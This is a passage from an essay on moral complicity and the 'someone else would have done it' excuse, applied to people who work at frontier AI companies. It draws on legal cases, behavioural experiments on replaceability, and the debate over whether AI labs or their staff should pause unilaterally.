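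Calling an act wrong still matters when we approve of it as the lesser evil, because it means the person who chose it has something to answer for. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, work out what answering for it could involve. They imagine a doctor at a fertility clinic whose board presses its doctors to routinely sell extra treatments, despite little evidence that they work. The doctor did not make the policy, but the clinic cannot carry it out without doctors, so a doctor who offers the treatments contributes a good deal.

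Stanbury and colleagues conclude that this doctor owes a response, which need not be heroic but must be more than a token gesture. The doctor could challenge the policy, play a smaller part in it, or at least admit and defend that part openly while raising concerns. Whether the doctor is to blame, all things considered, depends partly on the response. Evan Hubinger gave a response of this kind when he said publicly, while continuing to work at Anthropic, that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That does not settle whether his response is enough. Arendt's officials would also have said that they had chosen the lesser evil, and they stopped taking responsibility for it.

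### Help that may not have mattered: *State v. Tally*

Criminal courts have less room to recognise degrees of complicity. An English statute of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), makes anyone who aids or procures a serious crime liable to punishment "as a principal offender". Courts therefore have to decide whether help that made no provable difference counts at all.

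John B. Tally was a circuit judge in Alabama. His brothers-in-law, the Skeltons, set out with guns after a man named Ross, who was travelling to Stevenson. Quimbee's *State v. Tally* relates that one of Ross's relatives telegraphed ahead to warn him. Tally then telegraphed the operator at Stevenson, "Do not let the party warned get away," and added, "Say nothing." The operator could have handed Ross the warning before Ross got down from his carriage, but did not. Three of the Skeltons opened fire. Ross reached cover behind a building, where the fourth killed him.

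Ross might well have died even if he had received the warning, but the Alabama Supreme Court held in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* that this did not matter. It was enough that Tally's help to the killers had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". The case was an impeachment, not a criminal trial, but the court had to decide whether Tally had been an accomplice to murder. In August 1894, in a judgment written by McClellan, it found him guilty and removed him from office.

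A lost chance is close to what Lepora and Goodin mean by a potentially essential contribution. The idea also undermines the "someone else will build it" argument as people usually make it. A researcher who is 90 per cent sure that someone else would build the system admits a 10 per cent chance that nobody would, and that chance is enough by the standard in *Tally*. But the court was considering whether the killers needed help, not whether a second helper was ready to send the same telegram. If one had certainly been ready, Tally would not have deprived Ross of any chance, and he would not have been complicit under the court's test.

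### Victims who would have died anyway: *Erdemović*

Dražen Erdemović was a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked the enclave of Srebrenica in July 1995. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* describes how Bosnian Muslim men were separated from the women and taken to execution sites. Erdemović helped to shoot them. He told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) that he had refused at first. According to a separate opinion by Judge Ninian Stephen, published by the ICTY (1997), he said he was told, "If you are sorry for them, stand up, line up with them". He had a wife and a nine-month-old son. If his account was true, refusing would have saved nobody, and he would have been killed too.

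Erdemovic pleaded guilty, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. On 7 October 1997, the appeal judges ruled by three to two that soldiers who kill innocent people cannot avoid conviction by pleading duress, though duress can reduce their sentence (ICTY, *The Appeals Chamber Rules That Drazen Erdemovic Should Enter a New Plea*, 1997).

McDonald and Vohrah (1997), in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah*, gave the fullest reasoning for the majority. They found no settled international rule, because the world's legal systems differed. Common-law courts generally reject duress as a defence to murder, while many others allow it. The two judges therefore relied on the purpose of the law of war, which they said is to protect defenceless people from armed men, who are often under orders and threats. They argued that an absolute rule protects these people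 better than one with exceptions. They would not make an exception for victims who were going to die anyway, because that would have meant weighing lives, which the rule was meant to prevent. Li (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li*, disagreed with them on another point but also rejected duress as a complete defence to the massacre of innocent people.

In his dissent, also published by the ICTY, presiding judge Antonio Cassese reviewed earlier war-crimes cases and found courts that had accepted duress even where the accused had killed. He concluded that the ordinary conditions for duress also apply to killing: the threat must be to life or limb, there must be no other way out, the crime must not be worse than the threatened harm, and the accused must not have put himself in that position. A man who kills to save himself can almost never meet the third condition, because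 his life is worth no more than his victim's. But Cassese thought such a man might meet it if others would have killed the victim anyway, since refusing would only have added his own death to the victim's. He did not believe the law should require martyrdom. Stephen also dissented on duress.

The judges also decided that Erdemović had not understood his plea, and sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and in 1998 received a five-year prison sentence.

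Even the dissent gives little support to someone who builds a dangerous technology because others would. For Cassese, the certainty that the victims would die anyway mattered only because Erdemović himself faced death. Neither side suggested that a volunteer could be excused just because someone else would have taken his place. Cassese would have denied the defence to a soldier who freely joined a unit that he knew intended such crimes. The chemist who turns down a post loses a salary rather than his life, and he was free not to apply. The majority's ruling is weaker evidence about morality because it rested partly on what a clear rule would achieve, and a rule can be worth having even if some of the people it condemns did nothing wrong.

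### When the catastrophe never comes

Ross died, and so did many people in Dresden, but a company that trains a dangerous model may never cause harm on that scale. If the company does no wrong, its staff and suppliers have no wrong to share in. This is the hardest objection to claims of complicity in AI. Waiting to see whether harm follows does not resolve it, because two researchers who did the same work with the same knowledge could then differ in complicity depending on later events, and neither could find out in time to act on it.

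The alternative is that the company does wrong as soon as it exposes people to a grave risk without their consent. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never learns of it. Hardly anyone would say the man had done nothing wrong, since he had no right to risk the neighbour's life. An act can wrong someone without making her worse off, as when a burglar lets himself into a house, takes nothing and leaves no trace.

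Exposing people to risk without their consent cannot always be wrong, because everyone does it by driving, lighting a fire or going to work with a cold. But drivers impose small risks on each other for mutual benefit, under rules that apply to them all, and a pedestrian may also drive at other times. If a few companies run even a 1 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, and most of those people will never impose a comparable risk in return.

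The other objection is that a risk may be nothing more than ignorance. The bullet was always in a different chamber, so the neighbour was never going to die, and it is hard to say how the gamble harmed him. This is a good reason to doubt that risk is a kind of harm, but not to doubt that the man acted wrongly, given what he knew. Complicity requires only that the principal did wrong, so someone who handed him the revolver, knowing what he meant to do with it, would bear some blame even though nobody was hurt.

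If imposing the risk is a wrong, the company has already committed it by the time it trains the model, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Even if a replacement would have imposed the same risk, the accounts of Kutz, Gardner, and Lepora and Goodin apply here as they do to the burglary or the bombing.

Imposing a risk on others is sometimes justified, though. If a bus driver collapses, a passenger may grab the wheel and steer, even though she might crash. She needs nobody's consent, because everyone on board is safer if she steers. Amodei's case for Anthropic is similar. If the company lowers the total risk, including the risk from its own models, from 10 to 9 per cent, then each person is less likely to die, and it is difficult to see what any of them could complain of. The company's staff would then not be complicit in any wrong that needed further justification. The comparison with the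 bus fails if Anthropic has caused its rivals to speed up, as Zarkesh thinks it has.

Benefits can also justify a risk. A surgeon may expose a patient to a 2 per cent chance of death to cure a disease that would probably kill her. But surgeons ask first, and AI companies expose everyone to the same risk of catastrophe while the benefits would go to some people more than others. A 70-year-old with cancer might accept a 5 per cent risk for the sake of a cure that the parents of a healthy child would not accept, and helping the cancer patient does not obviously settle what the company owes the parents.

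Nobody can ask eight billion people individually whether they accept a risk, so regulators decide on the public's behalf which risks from aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors are acceptable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents assigned the main responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the study, AI safeguards comparable to those in other industries are new or missing, while competition gives developers reasons to skimp on precautions whose absence mostly hurts other people. Economists call this moral hazard. A company in that position may be right that the benefits of its work outweigh the danger, but it is a poor judge of that and has more reason than a surgeon to let somebody else decide.

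A company that relies on the no-difference version has neither justification. It does not claim to make anyone safer, because it says total risk would be the same without it. Nor can it appeal to the diseases its models might cure, because if a rival would have built the same technology just as soon, the rival's models would have cured them too.

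## Experiments on how people use and judge the excuse

Philosophers disagree about whether "someone else would have done it" justifies anything. Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves this, and psychologists have tested whether people hold others less responsible when it is true. These experiments can show when people rely on the argument and when others accept it, but not whether it is sound, since people might accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

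### Selling the life of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested whether markets weaken people's moral standards. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse, after showing them a video of gas killing several mice. Fifty-seven people (46 per cent) took the money, and their mice were gassed.

Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20. In each pair, the seller had a mouse in their care, which died if the seller and buyer agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72 per cent) were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 per cent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

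Only the larger market in this study tests the replacement excuse. In the two-person market, a seller who refused saved the mouse, because no other seller could step in. The larger market had more sellers than buyers, so if one seller refused, another might sell a different mouse instead. The excuse should have raised the share of sellers willing to sell there, but that share was only four percentage points higher than in the two-person market, a difference equivalent to fewer than two of the two-person market's 36 sellers.

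The rise from 46 to 72 per cent may be due entirely to repeated choices rather than to the market. People who decided alone chose once, whereas traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of the market and of repetition separately in a study of 666 students in Zurich. Participants could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

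| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had compared the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, and Bartling and colleagues found almost the same gap between them. But when the number of rounds was equal, the market made no significant difference. Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the share is counted, because ten rounds give a person ten chances to accept a low price. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the share after ten rounds was about 57 per cent with or without a market, still well above 41 per cent.

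Breyer and Weimann (2013) argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the mouse results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. Falk and Szech (2015) replied in *Institutions and morals* that this reinterpretation was unwarranted. That exchange came years before the Zurich study, so it does not answer the objection about repetition.

Bartling and colleagues tested only the two-person market, so their criticism doesn't affect the replacement excuse, and they don't claim that markets never weaken morals. Some evidence for the excuse comes from markets in which people can trade several units. According to *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a summary of a later market experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that the excuse explained why moral standards eroded completely in such markets.

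### When one refusal may save nothing

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) varied whether a person's choice was decisive. They put 128 people into groups of eight and assigned each group eight mice. Each person chose privately whether to take €10, and if anyone in the group took it, all the group's mice died. Anyone who expected another member to take the money could therefore think refusing was pointless.

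In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse. Every group had at least one member who took it, so all 128 mice died.

If groups had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The people who decided alone also appear to be the same 124 as in the 2013 study, so the two mouse results are not independent. A second experiment is better evidence. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer, and in groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of the 120 people in groups. Each person made a single choice in both comparisons, so the objection about repetition doesn't apply.

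Falk and colleagues also asked people in the groups how likely it was that all seven others would refuse. The less likely they thought this was, the more often they took the money. To see why, suppose someone minds the deaths of the eight mice as much as losing €50. That person would turn down €10 if deciding alone. But if there is only a 10 per cent chance that everyone else will refuse, refusing prevents an expected loss worth €5, so taking the €10 looks better.

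In both experiments, about 18 per cent of the people who were certain their choice would change nothing still refused the money, though in the charity version that was only three people out of 17.

Participants heavily overestimated their chance of being decisive, so they did not exaggerate how replaceable they were. The actual chance in the charity groups was about 0.2 per cent. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 observers with no stake in the outcome, who gave similar estimates. This suggests that participants were not bending their beliefs to suit themselves. The result differs from the motivated reasoning that Zarkesh describes at Anthropic, but his former colleagues had spent years on their work, while the students in Bonn had only €10 at stake.

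People in groups became more selfish with experience. When participants in groups learned that someone had destroyed the donation and then chose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people deciding alone.

In another version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. The first to choose behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43.3 per cent of them took the money. But once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later also took the money. In the second round, 76.7 per cent of those who went first took the money. Only two of the 30 groups preserved their donation in each round.

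Falk and colleagues describe these choices as selfish, but the 145 people could no longer do anything for the charity. Anyone who accepts the moral premise would say the lost donation did not make taking €10 wrong. Counting their choices can't settle whether that is correct, but it does show how few people will give up money on principle once the outcome is fixed.

Many participants probably disliked the result they helped to produce. Falk and colleagues estimate that the deaths of eight mice were as bad for the average participant as losing about €71, though this figure depends on assumptions about how such feelings vary between people. They also estimate that only about 9 per cent would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone. The groups' situation was close to Parfit's flat valley, in which refusing helps only if the others refuse too.

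The groups resemble rival companies more than applicants for the chemist's post, because all eight members could take €10 and none filled a place that another had left.

### When people already condemn the act

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied a situation closer to the chemist's, in which a competitor might do the profitable thing if a more conscientious person declines. They ran a series of experiments to test whether people in this situation use the excuse to justify acting selfishly.

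Whether people use the excuse seems to depend on whether there is a social norm against the act. The working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reports that people did not use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir claim only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits use of the excuse.

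If this is right, the excuse is most tempting where people have not yet agreed that something is wrong. Engineers who train powerful AI models may find it easier to use than chemists who make nerve agents, because the chemists are breaking a well-established norm. No such norm forbids training the models, even if some of the engineers think the work could end in catastrophe.

This does not fit easily with the charity experiment, where being in a group made people more selfish even though most people presumably disapprove of taking money meant for children with cancer. The difference in design may explain the discrepancy, since one person's refusal in the charity groups achieved nothing unless seven others also refused.

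A norm also doesn't stop everyone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 other students how most people would rate taking 20 francs at the leprosy patient's expense, and 61 said most people would call it unacceptable. In the single-round experiments, about 41 per cent of participants were willing to do it for 10 francs.

### Whether replaceable people get less responsibility

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested how people judge someone who could have been replaced. Participants read about villages where each ship needed one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and where other craftspeople might have been able to step in. The ship was always finished, and participants rated each of the three workers' responsibility for it from 0 to 100.

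In Wu and Gerstenberg's model, people imagine that the carpenter had said no and ask how likely it is that another carpenter would have said yes. If there are *n* others, and each would have been available with a probability of *p*, the chance of finding a replacement is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose there are three other carpenters in each of two villages. In the first, each has a 25 per cent chance of being free, so the chance that at least one could replace the carpenter is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. In the second, each has a 75 per cent chance of being free, and the chance of a replacement is about 0.98. The model predicts that people will hold the carpenter less responsible in the second village, even though he did the same work in both.

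The model also predicts that each extra replacement counts for less than the one before. If each of the other carpenters has a 75 per cent chance of being free, the chance of a replacement is 0.75 with one other carpenter and about 0.94 with two, and a third adds only about 0.05.

Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 people each. They recruited participants online for the first two and used Stanford undergraduates for the third. In every experiment, half the participants rated craftspeople and half rated gears in a machine.

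- In the first, the number of possible replacements varied from none to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference.
- In the second, the replacements also differed in how busy they were. Craftspeople with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, and those with four readily available ones got 63.3.
- In the third, participants also learned how busy the craftspeople who did the work had been. This had no clear effect on their ratings, but replaceability still lowered them.

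Participants judged people less responsible when they were replaceable, but still held them substantially responsible. The model fitted to the first experiment predicts a responsibility rating of about 88 for someone nobody could replace and about 60 for someone certain to be replaced. A minority of participants ignored replacements altogether. In the first experiment, 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople gave ratings that better fit the view that everyone who does an equal part is equally responsible.

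Participants treated gears much like people. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg explain that they had originally reported assigning participants randomly to the two halves but had not done so. This weakens comparisons between craftspeople and gears but does not affect the main result, because each participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

The similarity also suggests that the ratings reflect causal importance, since people don't blame gears. Wu and Gerstenberg say that their model covers causal rather than moral responsibility. They tested only good outcomes, so participants were giving credit for a ship, whereas the chemist wants to know about blame for a weapon. They expect the same pattern for blame and cite Falk and Szech's mouse study in support, but that study measured people's behavior rather than their judgments of blame.

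Wu and Gerstenberg cite 2020 work by Gantman and colleagues, which found that people hold someone who makes a decision more responsible than someone who carries it out. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that this may be because the person who carries it out is easier to replace. If so, the public might judge an AI company's executives more harshly than its engineers. But the finding has other possible explanations, such as the decision-maker's greater control.

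*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found in three experiments that people seem more responsible when they have influence over others, especially when they know what impact they might have. People who judge companies the same way would give Anthropic credit if its example makes its rivals more careful, as Amodei says it does, and hold it more responsible if its example makes them go faster.

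### Whether common opinion is evidence

Philosophers who reject the moral premise often rely on intuition, such as the feeling that the replaceable hangman does wrong. The ship experiments offer at most limited support for defending the hangman by appeal to common opinion. They show that most people's sense of responsibility is sensitive to replacements, but the participants did not say that replaceable people bear no responsibility, and they were not asked whether anyone had acted rightly. Their ratings fit Lepora and Goodin's view that being replaceable lowers blame without removing it, but they also fit the view that people confuse how important someone was with how well that person behaved.

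The experiments on behaviour could undermine an intuition about the excuse if they showed that people find it convincing mainly when they gain by it. Falk and colleagues' results don't show that, since observers and participants made similar forecasts of what others would do. But the comparison didn't cover beliefs about whether it was all right to take the money. A participant might forecast honestly and still be too quick to conclude that the forecast made taking the money acceptable.

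Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

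## Should an AI company or its staff stop alone?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he gave up more than the €10 that the students in Bonn gave up by refusing to kill a mouse. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the AI industry altogether rather than moving to a company he thought more careful.

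Some people who fear AI think that Coxon's former colleagues should leave too, and that Anthropic should stop. The essayist Scott Alexander named this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it in "Against SURA". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. According to SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Countries should also restrict AI even if they expect the race to continue without them.

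Alexander would prefer all governments and companies to agree on a pause, and he does not defend the race. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a mutual pause gets exasperated with an opponent who keeps replying as if only one side would stop. Alexander and his critics disagree about what to do without such a deal.

### Alexander's case

As Mowshowitz summarises it, the argument runs roughly like this:

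1. A worldwide pause would be best, and people should work for one, but it probably won't happen.
2. Much of the remaining hope lies in a fallback, in which companies that care about safety lead the field.
3. The fallback works only if those companies stay ahead and employ people who care about safety.
4. A call to stop alone persuades only those who listen, and they are the people and companies the fallback needs.
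5. So the call sacrifices the fallback for the sake of the worldwide pause, and it may not even make that pause more likely.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) gives more detail on the fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C. Under this plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. A company that stopped years earlier would have no lead left to use in this way.

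The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that precautions are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, so he has less reason than Coxon to want anyone to stop today. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

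Some invented figures show what the argument depends on. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Humanity's chance of surviving AI is 95 per cent with a pause and 60 per cent under the fallback. The overall chance of survival is:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67

Now suppose the careful companies stop alone. The alarm this causes raises the chance of a worldwide pause to 30 per cent, but if no pause comes, careless companies take the lead and the chance of survival is only 45 per cent. The overall chance of survival falls from 0.67 to 0.60, so Alexander is right in this case. If the chance without a pause falls only to 55 per cent, the overall chance stays at 0.67. If the chance without a pause was only 10 per cent to begin with and drops to 5 per cent, stopping raises the overall chance from 0.27 to 0.32.

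Alexander accepts that SURA could make sense for people who believe that alignment is almost certain to fail, at least in a race, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help to bring about a pause. These three beliefs are about effects. The fourth on his list is that racing to build superintelligence is evil in itself.

### Replies about what stopping would do

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation certainly drew publicity, but it is harder to say whether it brought a pause closer, since Sanders had already called for AI regulation. Several people had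 already left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, and Coxon's departure was still widely noticed, so the public may not lose interest as resignations become common.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause is unlikely and that much of the hope lies in the fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks it applies to the world as a whole, which needs some people to prepare the fallback and others to campaign for a pause. It doesn't follow, in his view, that any particular researcher should prepare the fallback. He is unsure whether one more person stopping helps or hurts the fallback, but expects that reasonable forms of SURA would help even the fallback.

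The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, questions whether the fallback is worth protecting. Judging by Anthropic's behaviour, CA23 thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, so that it can then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 credits Anthropic with one of the few fully worked-out plans and with probably improving its competitors' safety practices, but on present evidence expects the company's lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would lose little of the fallback by stopping, because it could not do much alignment research in that time.

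Alexander could answer that the careful companies need a lead only over the careless ones. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic in the final pause, the three could pause for as long as their lead over Chinese developers, which is probably several months. But then the fallback also requires an agreement between rivals, and they would have to make it when each had the most to gain by breaking it. The danger might be more obvious by then, which would help, but anyone who thinks the companies could agree at that point needs to explain why they can't agree now.

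Irving thinks Alexander's argument works only against a crude unilateral pause, and says that Alexander admits this late in his post. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It invites others to join, and if nobody does, it resumes training.

Irving argues against a company promising to pause only if its competitors do, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what they were doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and later work out with others how to make their definitions compatible.

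This largely answers Alexander, because it limits what the company can lose. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for one month is still about two months ahead if nobody follows. A company with CA23's lead of less than a month would fall behind, though it would also have had little lead to use for the fallback. If the pause covers only large training runs, research continues and the delay is small, as the forecasts for Anthropic's six-week postponement showed.

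A problem with the exit clause is that rivals who know the pause will end if they ignore it can wait. A rival that races only because it fears being left behind might join, since the pause removes that fear, but a rival that wants to win would wait, and would probably do the same under any other voluntary scheme.

### Replies that would stand if stopping changed nothing

If a company's pause influenced no competitor and an employee's resignation persuaded nobody, the replies that rely on the effects of stopping would fail, but some of Alexander's critics would still object to building AI.

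Mowshowitz begins by saying that if you find you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious response is to stop. He says you need a "damn good reason" to continue. Deontologists think certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Mowshowitz is not one, but he thinks this work looks evil by their standards. A deontologist could call it evil even if someone else were certain to do it instead.

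Without the deontology, Mowshowitz's principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It doesn't refute Alexander's reason for careful companies to continue, but it does mean that reason needs evidence. If nobody knows whether a careful company lowers total risk, the company should stop under this principle, whereas someone who only compares outcomes would be indifferent.

Coxon made a different kind of objection. According to Stanciuc, he said that private companies should not decide by themselves to develop such systems. The objection would hold even if Anthropic did lower total risk, just as a neighbour who repairs your roof well still had no right to climb onto it uninvited. But if Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, a private company is still making the decision. The objection therefore supports laws and treaties more directly than stopping alone.

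Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares Alexander's fallback with an American technology entrepreneur's post, which he finds openly domineering. He says the two plans are very different in tone but essentially the same. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it quickly before the bad people do.

Buterin then uses Alexander's own essays from the 2010s against him. In them, Alexander argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Careful argument is such a method because it is easier to prove true things than false ones, whereas violence works just as well for bad people. Buterin thinks the fallback is like violence in this respect, since anyone who is sure of being on the good side can use it. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better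 if everyone did the same, and the world would be terrible if every group that trusts itself raced to superintelligence.

This argument doesn't depend on whether one company's refusal would slow the others, but it does face Glover's objection to such tests, that the act must be described in full. Alexander might say that he recommends racing only to companies that really are more careful and have already tried to reach an agreement, and that a world in which only those companies raced would not be so bad. Buterin can reply that no company can follow that rule, because it can only act on its belief that it is more careful. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders later believed the same about themselves and OpenAI.

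Only one of the two plans ends with a pause, so Buterin's claim that they are the same is too strong. Until the pause was due, though, outsiders could not tell from the companies' behaviour which plan they were following.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says he has always favoured bargaining first, but he denies that the better side should "unilaterally surrender" when bargaining fails. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through an election. He would not ask Ukrainians to desert, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate the public square.

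Pace answers with analogies of his own:

- Drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy.
- One country is racing to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction. A third country starts to do the same, so that it can seize power first and then disarm the other.
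- A social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build a rival that is just as deadly, and plan to make it safe once everybody has joined.

In the first two cases, Pace asks what you should do about the second group after you have defeated the first. This makes it too easy to condemn the second group, because it no longer has anyone to forestall. The platform case is a fairer comparison because the first platform is still running, and the question is whether to join its rival.

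It also shows a risk that most of Alexander's examples leave out, which is that a careful AI company could cause the catastrophe it hopes to prevent. A Democratic candidate who stays in the race does not risk accidentally causing a Republican victory, and Ukraine's army does not endanger Ukraine as Russia's does. Alexander's nuclear example comes closest, since stockpiles can cause accidents, but warheads have no aims of their own. His analogies fit best if the danger from AI depends mainly on who builds it, and Pace's if it depends mainly on whether anyone does.

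### Can a company have integrity?

SURA assigns moral obligations to companies as well as people, which makes sense only if companies can have them. Suppose three directors must decide whether to pause, and have agreed to do so if the next model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
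| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately, the company's position is that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are inadequate, and the company should not pause. No director holds that combination of views. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used cases like this to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, which has to keep its judgements consistent and can be responsible if it doesn't. Sceptics reply that only the directors voted, and that only people can have intentions or feel guilt.

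Most of what matters here doesn't depend on whether a company is itself an agent. If it is, the company does the wrong and its staff may be complicit. If it isn't, the directors and staff do the wrong together, and Kutz would hold them accountable for taking part. The question matters mainly for promises. The people who wrote Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment may all have left by 2033. If only people can have obligations, it is hard to explain why their successors should be bound by it. If a company can have obligations too, it is still bound by its promise after the staff have changed.

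Integrity is harder to attribute to a company than responsibility is. Williams thought that requiring George to set aside his deepest commitment would cut him off from the convictions behind his actions. A company can drift from its founding purpose, as Zarkesh thinks Anthropic did, but such a demand could injure only the company's members. If closing a weapons firm would lead to more deaths, its managers could not object to keeping it open on the grounds that the firm would be untrue to itself.

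People rely on a company's record of keeping its word, so a company that has promised to stop has a reason to do so even if stopping changes nothing. Anthropic announced that it was removing its pause commitment. It therefore did not break its word in the way a company would by quietly continuing to train despite such a commitment, but its next promise will still be harder to believe.

So employees may have reasons of integrity to resign, even though the company has no such reason to close. The distinction matters most for a chief executive. If he comes to feel about AI as George feels about nerve gas, he can resign like any other employee. But if he closes the company because of that feeling, he is also deciding for its investors and staff.

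### Duties to investors and staff

In September, Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) mentions Anthropic's offering on 19 November. A pause could cost the new shareholders a lot of money.

Shareholders have less power to forbid a pause than people often assume. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors who paused for safety would have a good legal defence. The law does less to make them pause, because only shareholders, and not the public that bears the risk, can sue over how directors strike that balance.

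A duty to investors cannot make a wrong act morally right. A builder who discovers that a half-finished block of flats will collapse must not complete it just because the buyers have paid deposits. He owes them a refund, or an apology if he can't repay them. The duty to investors matters only if continuing is otherwise permissible, in which case it is a reason not to pause over something trivial.

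A company can also reduce the conflict in advance. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Investors who accept those terms have little reason to complain when the company pauses. The commitment becomes harder to keep as a company borrows more and sells shares to people counting on rapid growth.

Staff also have claims on the company, and Irving's proposal meets the main one, since capabilities researchers would move to other work rather than lose their jobs. In return, employees owe the company honest work and reasonable confidentiality, but they don't have to stay, so companies pay them to. Shares that vest over several years reward people for remaining even if they come to think the work is wrong, and would have given Coxon an excuse to wait until November. A company that wanted its researchers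 to judge the danger freely could let those who resign over safety keep their unvested shares, though some people who were tired of their jobs would then cite safety as their reason for leaving.

### What taking part requires

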